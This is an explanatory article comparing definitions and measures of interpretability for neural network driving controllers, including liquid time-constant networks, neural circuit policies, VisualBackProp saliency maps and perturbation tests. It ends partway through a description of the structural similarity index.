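# How Interpretability of Neural Network Controllers Is Defined and Compared Across Models

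## Neural network controllers and the architectures being compared

A neural network controller, also called a policy, is an artificial neural network that operates a machine. At each time step it takes sensor readings and returns an action, such as a steering angle for a car or a torque for a robot's joint. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until the actions are good enough, but an engineer cannot easily tell from the finished weights why the car turned when it did. Many papers therefore compare controllers by how interpretable they are as well as by how well they perform. The field has no agreed definition of interpretability, so the papers measure different things. They also compare networks built on different equations, and some of the quantities they plot, such as a neuron's "time constant", have meaning only within a particular network's equations.

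### Lane keeping

Many of these comparisons use lane keeping, which means steering a car so that it stays on its road. *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (Farsang and Grosu, 2026) describes a typical set-up. For each frame, a camera at the front of the car supplies an image of 48 by 160 pixels. A convolutional neural network extracts features from the image by passing small learned filters over it. A recurrent network of 19 neurons then combines these features with numbers it has kept from earlier frames and outputs a steering angle.

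The strip of pixels is the controller's observation, and the steering angle is its action. The environment state is the full physical situation, including the car's position in its lane, its heading, its speed, and how the road bends out of view. An observation contains only part of that state. A single frame does not show whether the car is drifting toward the verge or recovering from a drift. A recurrent network carries numbers from frame to frame, called its hidden state, which can supply some of the missing information. Lechner, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy*, judged a recurrent module essential for lane keeping.

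Farsang and Grosu trained their networks by imitation learning. A human drove, a recorder stored the images and steering angles, and training reduced the squared difference between the network's steering angle and the human's. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries actions and learns to choose those that earn more reward. Stanusoiu (2025) used reinforcement learning for tasks with incomplete observations, with recurrent networks that condensed past observations and actions into an approximate substitute for the environment state.

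Imitation training is open-loop, meaning the network's steering angle has no effect on the next image because the recording continues with whatever the human did. For testing, Farsang and Grosu moved the networks to VISTA, a simulator built on real driving data that generates new camera views according to the steering commands so far. In this closed-loop setting, a small steering error shifts the car and so changes the next image the controller must act on. Errors can therefore build up in a way that would not show up in a test on recordings.

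Scores on recordings are also a poor guide because they depend on how one counts errors. Farsang and Grosu tested nine architectures, whose mean loss on held-out recordings ranged from 0.139 to 0.218. The liquid time-constant network (LTC), a design explained below, had the second-worst loss, but it was narrowly the best when they gave sharp turns more weight. In the 2020 driving study by Lechner and colleagues, a standard recurrent network had the best score on recordings but failed to drive properly once the researchers added disturbances.

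The loop also affects what a network learns. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) compares closed-loop and open-loop training on a simple control problem, a simulated mass whose acceleration the network sets. The test loss passed through three distinct stages in closed-loop training but showed a sharp peak in open-loop training. The pattern was much the same for discrete-time and continuous-time recurrent networks. An account of how a network works after training on recordings may therefore not hold for the same architecture trained while in control.

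### Feedforward and gated networks

The simplest controller is a fully connected feedforward network. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. The network has no hidden state, so its action depends only on the current observation. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Embodied Control* describes such generic networks as the usual choice for motor control, with internal dynamics that are difficult to interpret. In this literature, "fully connected" can also describe recurrent networks in which every neuron sends its output to every other, such as the 19-neuron networks of Farsang and Grosu.

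A basic recurrent network computes its new hidden state $h_t$ from the old one and the current input $x_t$:

$$h_t = \sigma(W_{hh}h_{t-1} + W_{xh}x_t + b)$$

Here the $W$ terms are weight matrices, $b$ is a vector of offsets and $\sigma$ is a function that keeps the result within fixed limits. Such networks are hard to train on long sequences because the training signal tends to shrink or grow rapidly as it passes back through many steps.

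The long short-term memory network (LSTM) was the classic remedy. It keeps a second store of numbers, the cell state, and controls access to it with gates. A gate is a set of values between 0 and 1 that multiply another signal. The network computes these values at each step from the current input and the previous hidden state. Zong, Bierly and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* that the forget gate determines how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate how much new information enters, and the output gate how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state. Suppose one cell in a lane-keeping LSTM stored the direction of the current bend. It could hold that value through the bend if its forget gate stayed near 1, and drop it within a frame if the gate fell to 0.

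The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler version of the long short-term memory (LSTM) unit, with a single state and two gates. A reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into a candidate for the new state, and an update gate sets the proportions in which the candidate and the old state are mixed.

### Continuous time and the liquid time constant

The remaining architectures start from differential equations, which specify how fast each neuron's state is changing at every moment. In the continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN) the hidden state $x$ follows

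$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{x}{\tau} + f(x, I)$$

where $I$ is the input and $f$ is a small neural network. The first term pulls the state back toward zero, and the time constant $\tau$ sets how quickly. If $f$ were zero, a neuron with a $\tau$ of one second would lose about 63% of its value in a second. Training chooses $\tau$, and it then stays fixed whatever the camera shows. (Feedback through $f$ can still speed up or slow down the network as a whole.) The CT-RNN is closer to the basic recurrent network than it looks. Approximate the equation in steps of length 1 with $\tau$ also equal to 1, and the old state cancels out, which leaves $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, I_t)$.

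The liquid time-constant network changes one thing. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018), in *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators*, introduced the idea, and Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, gave it the form now in common use. They replace the drive $f$ with $f \cdot (A - x)$, where $A$ is a learned constant. The drive now weakens as the state approaches $A$. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in $x$ gives

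$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\left[\frac{1}{\tau} + f(x, I)\right]x + f(x, I)\,A$$

The bracket now stands where $1/\tau$ stood in the CT-RNN. Its reciprocal is the effective time constant,

$$\tau_{sys} = \frac{\tau}{1 + \tau f(x, I)}$$

and since $f$ depends on the input, so does $\tau_{sys}$. Take a neuron with a $\tau$ of one second. When $f$ is 0 it responds on a scale of one second, when $f$ is 1 on a scale of half a second, and when $f$ is 4 on a scale of a fifth of a second. The weights inside $f$ do not change after training. Only the output of $f$ changes, from moment to moment.

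The same $f$ also appears in the last term, so changing it alters both the LTC neuron's time constant and the value its state settles at. With the input and $f$ held constant, that value is $A\tau f/(1+\tau f)$, which in the example is half of $A$ when $f$ is 1 and four-fifths of $A$ when $f$ is 4. Hasani and colleagues also proved that, for a sigmoid-shaped $f$, both the time constant and the state stay within finite limits however large the input grows.

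The equation comes from biology. In the nerve cell models that Farsang and Grosu review, an electrical synapse passes a current in proportion to the voltage difference across it, and a network of such synapses reduces to a CT-RNN. A chemical synapse has channels that open with a probability that depends on the sending neuron, and a network of these synapses gives the LTC. Farsang and Grosu use "time constant" for the whole factor that multiplies the state, which is the reciprocal of what Hasani and colleagues mean by the term. A high value therefore implies a fast neuron in Farsang and Grosu's usage but a slow one in Hasani and colleagues' usage.

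### Closed-form networks and liquid capacitance

An LTC has a practical drawback. A computer has to solve its differential equation numerically, with several small solver steps for every camera frame. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks*, looked for a formula that gives the state directly at any time $t$. They derived an approximate solution for a single neuron and checked it on a trained lane-keeping network, where it reproduced the output neuron's activity with a mean squared error of 0.006. The formula was awkward to train, though, because its exponential term dies away so fast. They replaced the exponential with a sigmoid $\sigma$ and put learned networks in place of the constants, which produced the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC):

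$$x(t) = \sigma(-f\,t)\odot g + [1 - \sigma(-f\,t)]\odot h$$

The symbol $\odot$ means element-wise multiplication, and $f$, $g$ and $h$ are networks that take the state and the input. When $f$ is positive, the mixture shifts from $g$ to $h$ as time passes. A CfC runs at least ten times faster than networks that need a solver. These substitutions make the CfC a new model patterned on the LTC's solution, so a finding about an LTC's inner workings does not automatically apply to a CfC.

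It also looks a good deal like a gated network. *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* (2023) uses the CfC in discrete steps and treats $f$ as an adaptive gate, on the ground that without continuous time there is no time constant to speak of. Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, make the reverse translation for the LSTM: a forget gate near 1 amounts to a very long time constant, and one near 0 to a very short one. The algebra bears them out. A simple discrete step of length $\Delta t$ turns the LTC equation into

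$$x_{t+\Delta t} = \left[1 - \Delta t\left(\tfrac{1}{\tau} + f\right)\right]x_t + \Delta t\, f A$$

and the bracket does the work of a forget gate. When a paper finds "liquid" networks more interpretable than "gated" ones, then, the presence of an adaptive time scale cannot by itself be the explanation, since both have one.

The liquid-resistance liquid-capacitance network (LRC) adds a second adaptive quantity. In a cell membrane, capacitance governs how much charge it takes to change the voltage, so a high capacitance makes for a sluggish neuron. The LRC computes the inverse of capacitance, written $\epsilon$, from the state and the input at each step:

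$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\sigma(f)\,\epsilon\,h + \tanh(u)\,\epsilon\,e$$

Here $h$ is the neuron's state, $f$ and $u$ depend on the state and the input, and $e$ is a constant. The factor $\epsilon$ scales both terms equally, so it can slow a neuron almost to a standstill without changing the value the neuron is approaching. The LTC's single $f$ cannot do this. To separate the effects of capacitance and resistance, Farsang and Grosu also built a reduced version, the LC, in which the capacitance adapts and the resistance stays fixed.

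### Neural circuit policies and the 19 neurons

A neural circuit policy (NCP) is a wiring plan that can use either LTC or CfC neurons, so a comparison between "an NCP" and "an LTC" may compare two wirings of the same neuron. The plan is modelled on the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Before the NCP, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2019) had used the worm's circuits as a model for small robot controllers. The NCP has four layers. Sensory neurons take in the features, interneurons process them, command neurons process them further, and motor neurons produce the action. According to Towards AI, the worm's connections are mostly one-way from the sensors to the interneurons, heavily recurrent among interneurons and command neurons, and one-way again from there to the motor neurons. About 90% of the possible connections are absent.

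The best-known NCP is the 2020 lane-keeping controller of Lechner and colleagues. It has 32 input features, 19 control neurons and 253 synapses, or weighted connections. Connecting each neuron to all 32 features and to the output of all 19 neurons would take 969 connections, so the NCP has about a quarter of the possible number. Yuan (2020) reports that the control network is 970 times sparser than the LSTM's in the same study and 241 times sparser than the CT-RNN's.

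These figures leave out the convolutional network that produces the 32 features. The complete system has 75,000 trainable parameters, according to AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020). Nearly all of these must belong to the image-processing part, since the control part has only 253 synapses. Researchers train the two parts together, yet they usually describe the whole system by its 19 neurons. *Liquid Neural Networks (2025)*, a paper on telecommunications, cites "as few as 19 liquid neurons" as evidence of what LTCs can do in complex autonomous systems.

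The small number of neurons invited claims about interpretability because one person can plot the activity of all 19 on a single page and look at every curve, which nobody can do for a network with millions of parameters. Ramin Hasani, one of the designers, told AIhub that the team could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision, and that this is impossible with larger deep learning models. MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons* says the system is simple enough that people can explain in detail how it works and need not treat it as a black box. The biological equations add to the appeal because each parameter corresponds to something in a nerve cell, such as a conductance or a resting voltage. In 2018, Lechner's *Neuronal Circuit Policies* had already claimed interpretable dynamics "at the cell level" for controllers of this family.

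Farsang and Grosu also argue that when a network has few neurons, each one has to learn a more meaningful feature. Their LSTMs and GRUs have fewer parameters per neuron than their LRCs, so they tried adding neurons to those networks to even out the total parameter counts, but the enlarged networks became less interpretable by their measures. They settled on 19 neurons for every architecture and accepted that the number of trainable parameters would differ.

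## Why there is no agreed definition of an interpretable controller

Farsang and Grosu judged their LSTMs less interpretable after enlarging them, but this result depended on measures they had chosen themselves, as they had no standard to adopt. They call determining how interpretable a model is "a tricky matter" and conclude that researchers have to design metrics specially for it. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, found no clear consensus on what interpretability means for neural networks in general. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, report the same for policies, and add that any claim about a policy's interpretability depends on the definition used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the concept as ill-defined.

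*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covered more than 250 papers and found disagreement even about how to classify the methods. Of the 238 papers clearly within the field, only 55 compared their explanations with those of another method. It is often impossible to look up which of two controllers is easier to understand, because nobody has measured both in the same way.

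### Lipton's distinctions

Much of this literature borrows its terms from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton separated transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which means getting useful information out of a trained model without necessarily learning how it works. Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts or its training.

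Simulatability is transparency of the whole model. A person should be able to work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the output in a reasonable time. Even the 19-neuron lane-keeping network may not meet this standard. If its equation solver takes six steps per camera frame, and a person with a calculator needs ten seconds for each of the 253 synapses at every step, computing one steering angle would take over four hours, not counting the much larger convolutional network.

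Lipton also pointed out that simulatability can refer to the size of the model or to the amount of computation behind a single output. A decision tree can be large but need little computation for each output, because each decision follows only one path. The two measures may also rank liquid networks differently. An LTC has fewer parameters than a CfC but needs a solver, so it could be more simulatable by size and less simulatable by computation.

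Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The biological argument for liquid networks appeals to this idea, but an engineer can know that a number is a conductance without knowing what it contributes to steering. The inputs are a bigger problem, because Lipton's condition rules out models with anonymous inputs, and the 32 features that enter the control network are unnamed numbers that a convolutional network learned to produce.

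Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on new data. Deep networks lack such guarantees, so none of the lane-keeping architectures meets the criterion, and it cannot be used to rank them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses the term differently, for models whose mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny, a standard that every controller with published weights would meet. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests the three notions, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions, because a person could compute the output of a three-neuron network by hand without knowing what any of the neurons represented.

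A post-hoc explanation of the lane-keeping controller might be a saliency map (an image marking the pixels that most influenced the steering angle), a set of earlier frames that produced similar activity in the network, or a sentence. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions in a game and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, put the strategy into words. Its explanations could be plausible without being true of the first model. Similarly, the caption "turning left because the road bends left" would suit most left turns, even if the network was following the shadow of a hedge.

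### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) ask how to determine whether a model is interpretable. They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a model in terms a person can understand, and they set out three levels of evaluation.

In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task. For example, safety engineers might use an explanation of a lane-keeping controller to look for faults in the controller before a road test. Their score would be the number of faults they found, and a natural baseline would be the number they found with an explanation written by a colleague.

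Human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task, which lay people can often do. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For lane keeping, anyone who can drive can guess the steering angle on a clear road, so the experimenter would have to choose frames in which the network steers oddly to test whether the explanation helped. In counterfactual simulation, participants say what would have to change in the scene for the car to turn the other way. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) ran a survey of this general kind on mathematical formulas. It tested simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval, though no specific protocol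 existed for measuring either property.

Functionally-grounded evaluation measures a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of connections in a network, instead of using human participants. It is cheap, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once human experiments have validated the proxy. Farsang and Grosu use only proxy scores. They correlate neurons with steering and compare saliency maps with and without added noise, but they report no experiment on whether people understand a high-scoring network better than a low-scoring one. User studies are also uncommon in the wider field, and Saulières found them in 55 of the 238 papers.

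### Four choices in any operational definition

An operational definition specifies how to measure interpretability, so that researchers can score two controllers. Whoever writes one has to choose a target for the explanation, a vocabulary, an audience and a score.

An explanation may target one action, the whole policy, or behaviour over time. An engineer might ask why the car steered three degrees left just now, how it steers in general, or why it drifted and recovered over the past ten seconds. Saulières found 176 works on policies and 90 on single actions but only 13 on sequences, and attributes this to the influence of research on classifiers, which mostly explains either one decision or the whole model. The shortage of work on sequences is a problem for cars because an accident report has to cover the seconds before the crash.

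Zhang and colleagues require explanations to use terms drawn from what people already know about the task. They suggest image patches or visual concepts for computer vision, words for language, and recurring sequence patterns for bioinformatics, but they list nothing for control. Distance from the lane centre, heading and curvature would be reasonable candidates, as would behaviours such as "entering a bend". The choice of terms limits what one can compare. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical examples). The same problem arises when comparing a controller that has ten influential pixels with one that has ten active neurons.

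The audience matters because people differ in what they know and how much time they have. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model if it confirms facts they know. They also suggest that someone operating a plant has to understand a decision quickly, while a scientist may have days. Zhang and colleagues count the Linux source code as interpretable, although they admit it might overwhelm a developer. It would not meet Lipton's strict notion of simulatability. Much of this disagreement is about who the reader is assumed to be, since a team of programmers with years to spend can understand a good deal of Linux.

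Even when the other choices are settled, the choice of score can change the result. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* counted correct answers, while earlier work it cites measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's output. A person who is always slightly off could do badly on the first score and well on the second. In Kohler and colleagues' experiments, decision trees beat neural networks on the time needed to compute an action, but networks could beat trees on policy size.

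The definitions in use for controllers fall into five families. The table gives a typical set of choices for each, though individual papers vary.

| What the definition asks | Target | Vocabulary | Audience | Example of a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs drive the output? | One action | Pixels or regions of the image | Anyone who can recognise a road | Similarity of saliency maps with and without noise |
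| How does the hidden state behave? | Behaviour over time | Curves of neural activity | An engineer who compares the curves with the road | Correlation between a neuron's activity and the steering |
| Do single neurons match single behaviours? | The whole policy | Named behaviours, such as a left turn | An engineer looking for the source of a fault | How much more the best-matching neuron tells about a behaviour than the second-best |
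| How hard is the policy to simulate or verify? | One action or the whole policy | Calculation steps, or formal statements about safety | A person working by hand, or a safety assessor | Computing time, size, or time to complete a proof |
| Does the network carry out a stated algorithm? | The whole policy | The algorithm's variables | A researcher with a hypothesis | How often changes inside the network have the effect the algorithm predicts |

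### What control adds

Most general work on interpretability is about models other than controllers. Lipton wrote mainly about supervised learning, and Zhang and colleagues rarely deal with recurrent networks. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) notes that recent frameworks for evaluating explanations primarily suit static supervised learning, where the explanation assigns importance to input features.

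A recurrent controller has memory, so it can receive the same image twice and steer differently. Suppose low sun whites out the camera for half a second in a bend. A well-trained network may use earlier frames to keep turning, and a saliency map of the white image would then show almost nothing about why it did so. The explanation has to include earlier frames, and the researcher has to decide how many.

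A controller's actions also affect its later inputs. Lipton discusses a medical model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because doctors had treated such patients more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, those patients would get less care and the prediction would no longer hold. Likewise, if a lane-keeping network steers left because the car is near the right-hand verge, its earlier steering may have put the car there. A full explanation would therefore have to include the car and the road as well as the network.

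This feedback complicates comparisons. Farsang and Grosu recorded neural activity in closed loop, so two networks could get different inputs on the same stretch of road, and some of the difference in their activity may come from how they drove. Kohler and colleagues raise a related problem with simulatability. A human operator might reread a policy at every step until the task ends, but in some tasks the number of steps depends on the policy. Adding up the effort over all the steps makes a policy that finishes quickly look easier to read. In their experiments, though, adding up computing time over whole episodes did not change the trade-offs between interpretability and performance.

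Behaviours also lack labels. An image classifier usually has a test set with the right answers marked, but a driving recording contains images and steering angles and does not mark where "recovering from a drift" begins and ends. A researcher has to define a behaviour before checking whether a neuron represents it, and a different threshold for what counts as a turn may change the result. Farsang and Grosu avoid labels by comparing each neuron with the network's own steering output, reasoning that the steering follows the road. However, a neuron could score well on this test by tracking the steering command even where the network had misjudged the road.

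### One definition or several

Lipton argues that the word "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, which suggests that a single definition would be a mistake. People want interpretability so that they can trust a model, learn about causes, predict how it will handle new conditions or check that it is fair. For a controller, these goals can differ sharply. A regulator may be satisfied with a proof that a car stays within certain limits, even if nobody can explain how the network does it, while an engineer who has to repair a fault needs that explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that some systems need no explanation, including aircraft collision avoidance.

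Others argue that nobody can test a claim about interpretability without a definition. Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that much of the field relies on "you'll know it when you see it". They point to fairness and privacy, where they say rigorous research grew after researchers formalised the criteria. A 2022 paper by Mansour and colleagues shows how small decision trees can solve certain mazes optimally, and concludes that interpretability need not reduce performance there. Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour and colleagues had no evidence that the trees were interpretable beyond the fact that they were trees. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* calls for objective measures alongside people's judgements, so that evaluations are consistent across domains and groups of users.

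In practice the two camps ask for much the same thing. Lipton denies that interpretability is a single concept but insists that every claim about it specify a definition. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who want formal definitions, expect different tasks to need different explanations. Researchers can probably do without a universal definition if each paper states its own, but they would still need to know whether a controller that does well by one definition tends to do well by the others.

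To investigate this, Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and performance on the task in each cell. Statistical analysis could then extract the underlying factors. If one factor accounted for most of the variation, a single definition might be enough. They acknowledge that the table would take a lot of work, because every cell needs an evaluation in a real application. For lane keeping, one row might be "find out why the car left its lane", and to fill it in, engineers would have to diagnose each of Farsang and Grosu's nine architectures.

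## Saliency maps and perturbation tests of which inputs drive the output

Under one definition, a controller is interpretable if someone can show which parts of its input determine its action, such as what in a camera image made the network steer a car out of its lane. Researchers can try to show this by computing a saliency map from the activity inside the network, or by altering part of the image and measuring how much the steering changes. Altering the image directly tests whether that part influences the steering, whereas a saliency map is closer to a hypothesis about which parts do. The best-known comparisons of liquid networks with other models nevertheless use saliency maps.

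### How VisualBackProp produces a map

The usual method in lane keeping is VisualBackProp, which Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) described as a tool for debugging self-driving cars. It uses feature maps, the grids of numbers that a convolutional network's filters produce as they pass over the image. The values are high where a filter's pattern is present. Deeper layers contain less irrelevant detail, but their grids are coarser, so the method uses the deep grids to identify the relevant parts of the image and the shallow ones to locate them precisely.

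1. Average all the feature maps in each layer, which leaves one grid per layer.
2. Enlarge the deepest averaged grid to the size of the grid before it. A deconvolution does this by spreading each value over the patch it came from, with every weight set to 1 and every offset to 0.
3. Multiply the two grids point by point.
4. Enlarge the result, multiply it by the next grid, and continue until the grid is as large as the input image. Then rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

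For example, a row in a shallow layer might have the values 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, while the deepest layer has two values for the same strip, 1.0 and 0.1. Enlarging the deep row to four values gives 1.0, 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, and multiplying the two rows value by value gives 0.2, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.06. If the 0.8 was a lane marking and the 0.6 a fence post, the marking stays bright and the post almost disappears, because the deepest layer responded weakly to the part of the strip containing the post.

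VisualBackProp takes less computation than running the network forward, so the car can display the map while driving. Bojarski and colleagues compared VisualBackProp with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction back through the layers and divides it among the neurons. The two methods produced similar maps, but VisualBackProp was about ten times faster.

The main alternative is the gradient of the steering output $y$ with respect to the brightness $I_{ij}$ of each pixel:

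$$G_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial I_{ij}}\right|$$

The gradient of the steering output with respect to a pixel measures how far the steering would move if the pixel became slightly brighter. Bojarski and colleagues object that the gradient can be large where the pixel's contribution is small. In a toy network with $y = 5I$, the gradient is 5 even when the pixel is black ($I = 0$) and contributes nothing. But the gradient accounts for every layer between the pixel and the steering. In a recurrent controller, it can also account for earlier inputs, since the present steering angle can be differentiated with respect to a pixel from half a second ago.

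VisualBackProp does neither. Bojarski and colleagues define the contribution of a pixel $X$ as

$$\phi(X) = \gamma(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e \in P}\frac{a_e}{a_e + b_e}\,w_e$$

where $\gamma(X)$ is the pixel's value and the sum covers every path $P$ from the pixel to the last convolutional layer. For each connection $e$ on a path, $w_e$ is its weight, and $a_e$ and $b_e$ are the activation and the offset of the neuron it leads to. They then prove that VisualBackProp computes something slightly different, with $c$ a constant:

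$$\phi_{VBP}(X) = c\,\gamma(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e \in P}a_e$$

One of the two formulas omits the weights, so a pixel can look important because of a path with a near-zero weight if the neurons along that path are active for some other reason. Bojarski and colleagues argue that the difference between the formulas matters little when the filters are small.

A bigger problem for comparing controllers is that both formulas stop at the last convolutional layer. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) points out that VisualBackProp ignores the later fully connected layers, which makes it hard to claim that the map shows what contributes to the output. In an LTC or LSTM controller, both formulas omit the recurrent network, which is the part being compared.

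The way VisualBackProp is computed also varies between papers. *Deep Steering* (2017) adds each layer's averaged grid back in after the multiplication, which keeps some detail that the original method would suppress. Two published VisualBackProp maps may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the controllers.

### Shifting the road under PilotNet

NVIDIA tested the saliency maps of PilotNet, its lane-keeping network, against actual steering. PilotNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones and no hidden state. It outputs the inverse of the turning radius, which is zero on a straight road and grows as the bend tightens. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, report that the maps highlighted lane lines and the lower edges of cars but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk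 line. The maps highlighted parked cars on a road without markings and the grass at the edge of another road. They also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the team knew, was absent from the training data.

To test whether these objects controlled the steering, the team divided each image into a salient part, made up of the pixels above a threshold on the saliency map plus a 30-pixel margin around them, and a background containing the rest. They shifted only the salient part sideways, then only the background, then the whole image, and plotted the median change in output over 200 images against the size of the shift. Shifting the salient part changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

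This is good evidence because it uses the network's real output, so it covers the fully connected layers that the map leaves out. It also tests the specific prediction that the car should steer further left if the lane appears further to the left.

The widening weakens the result somewhat. If it adds 30 pixels on each side, a lane line one pixel wide becomes a band of 61 pixels. The experiment is then evidence that a broad region around the highlighted objects drives the output, but it is weak evidence about their fine outlines, which make the maps look so persuasive. The team chose the 30 pixels by trial. They did not report the same test on a rival mask, such as one a person had drawn along the road edges without seeing the map. Such a mask might have done as well, since the road edges hold most of the information about where the lane is.

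### Masking what the network attends to

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built the saliency map into the controller. Their convolutional layers reduce an image of 80 by 160 pixels to a grid of 10 by 20 locations, each described by 64 numbers. At every step the network gives each location a weight, and the 200 weights add up to 1. It multiplies each location's numbers by its weight before passing them to an LSTM, which outputs the inverse turning radius. Unlike a VisualBackProp map, these attention weights are part of the calculation that produces the steering output.

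Training used three sets of recordings, totaling about 16 hours and 1.2 million frames. Attention had little effect on accuracy. On test recordings from the company Comma.ai, the attention networks had mean errors of 2.44 to 2.56 degrees, compared with 2.54 for a feedforward network and 2.58 for an LSTM without attention.

The second stage tested whether the attended regions affected the prediction. Kim and Canny scattered 500 random points over the attention map, with more points where the weights were high, and grouped them into clusters called blobs. They outlined each blob, blanked out the pixels inside the outline, and measured how much worse the prediction became. They kept the blobs that made a difference and removed the rest as spurious. The spurious blobs made up 62% of the total on the Comma.ai recordings and 58% on a second set of highway recordings.

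So more than half of what the network attended to had no measurable effect on how well it steered, even though attention was part of the controller. Kim and Canny explain that attention has to pass on anything that might matter, such as bushes in a part of the image where road signs often appear, and that later layers make the final decision. VisualBackProp has no such filter and stops before the later layers, so its maps probably contain some spurious regions.

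However, their filter can discard inputs that affect the steering. If the left and right lane lines each give the network enough information to steer by, masking either one alone changes nothing, so a test that masks one blob at a time would discard both. The filter also scores each blob by how much accuracy drops when it is masked. If a network had wrongly followed the shadow of a hedge, masking the shadow would improve its steering, and the filter could discard what an accident investigator wanted to find. It would be safer to record any change in the steering, whether or not it brought the car closer to what the human driver did.

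The masking method also matters. Kim and Canny's introduction describes setting the attention weights to zero, while their method section describes setting the pixels to zero. Zeroing the weights removes information from the LSTM's input, whereas zeroing the pixels puts a black shape with sharp edges on the road, and the network may respond to that shape. NVIDIA's shifted images have a milder version of this problem, since moving part of a picture leaves seams.

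### The 2020 study of neural circuit policies

The 19-neuron controller is known as interpretable largely because of *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, the 2020 driving study by Lechner, Hasani and colleagues. They compared it with a feedforward convolutional network adapted from NVIDIA's, a 64-unit LSTM and a 64-unit CT-RNN. The feedforward network was by far the largest. The complete NCP system has 75,000 parameters, and Yuan puts it at one sixty-third of the feedforward network's size, which implies about 4.7 million parameters in the feedforward network.

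In the open-loop part of the study, the team trained and tested the networks on recordings from public roads, rotating through ten splits of the data. In the closed-loop part, each network steered a real car around a private test track. The track's roads were narrower than public ones and had no lane markings, and networks trained on public roads did not transfer well to it. The team therefore recorded a human driving there and trained every network again on those recordings alone. They chose by hand which training checkpoint to use in the car, preferring earlier ones when the scores were close.

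They then added random noise to the camera images, with variances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and counted crashes at each level. The NCP withstood the noise better than the other models, including the LSTM that had done best on the recordings. They also computed VisualBackProp maps for the drives and measured how much the maps changed as the noise increased.

Hasani told AIhub that the NCPs concentrate on the curbside and the horizon, and called this behaviour "unique among artificial intelligence systems". That is hard to reconcile with the PilotNet maps, in which an ordinary convolutional network had highlighted road edges three years earlier. The track may also explain part of the result, because a road without lane markings offers little to steer by except its edges. The claim could still be true of the four networks in the study. A shift test like NVIDIA's could show whether moving the horizon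 changes the steering or whether the horizon merely activates the filters.

The word "auditable" in the title covers more than these maps. The study draws on Hasani's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, which uses "auditability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. Hasani starts with comprehensibility to humans but then defines interpretability as a method of investigating whether a model achieves goals such as causality, fairness, robustness and trust. By that definition, a crash count under noise is evidence of interpretability.

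Counting robustness to noise as part of interpretability makes the term too broad to be useful for comparing controllers. An engineer could train a network with millions of parameters on noisy images until noise hardly affected its driving, without understanding the network any better. Robustness is worth measuring, but if it counts toward interpretability, a finding that robust networks are also interpretable is partly true by definition.

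### What the structural similarity index measures

To put a number on the stability of a map, these studies use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2004 to judge the quality of images. It compares two images $x$ and $y$ in brightness, contrast and pattern:

$$\text{SSIM}(x, y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

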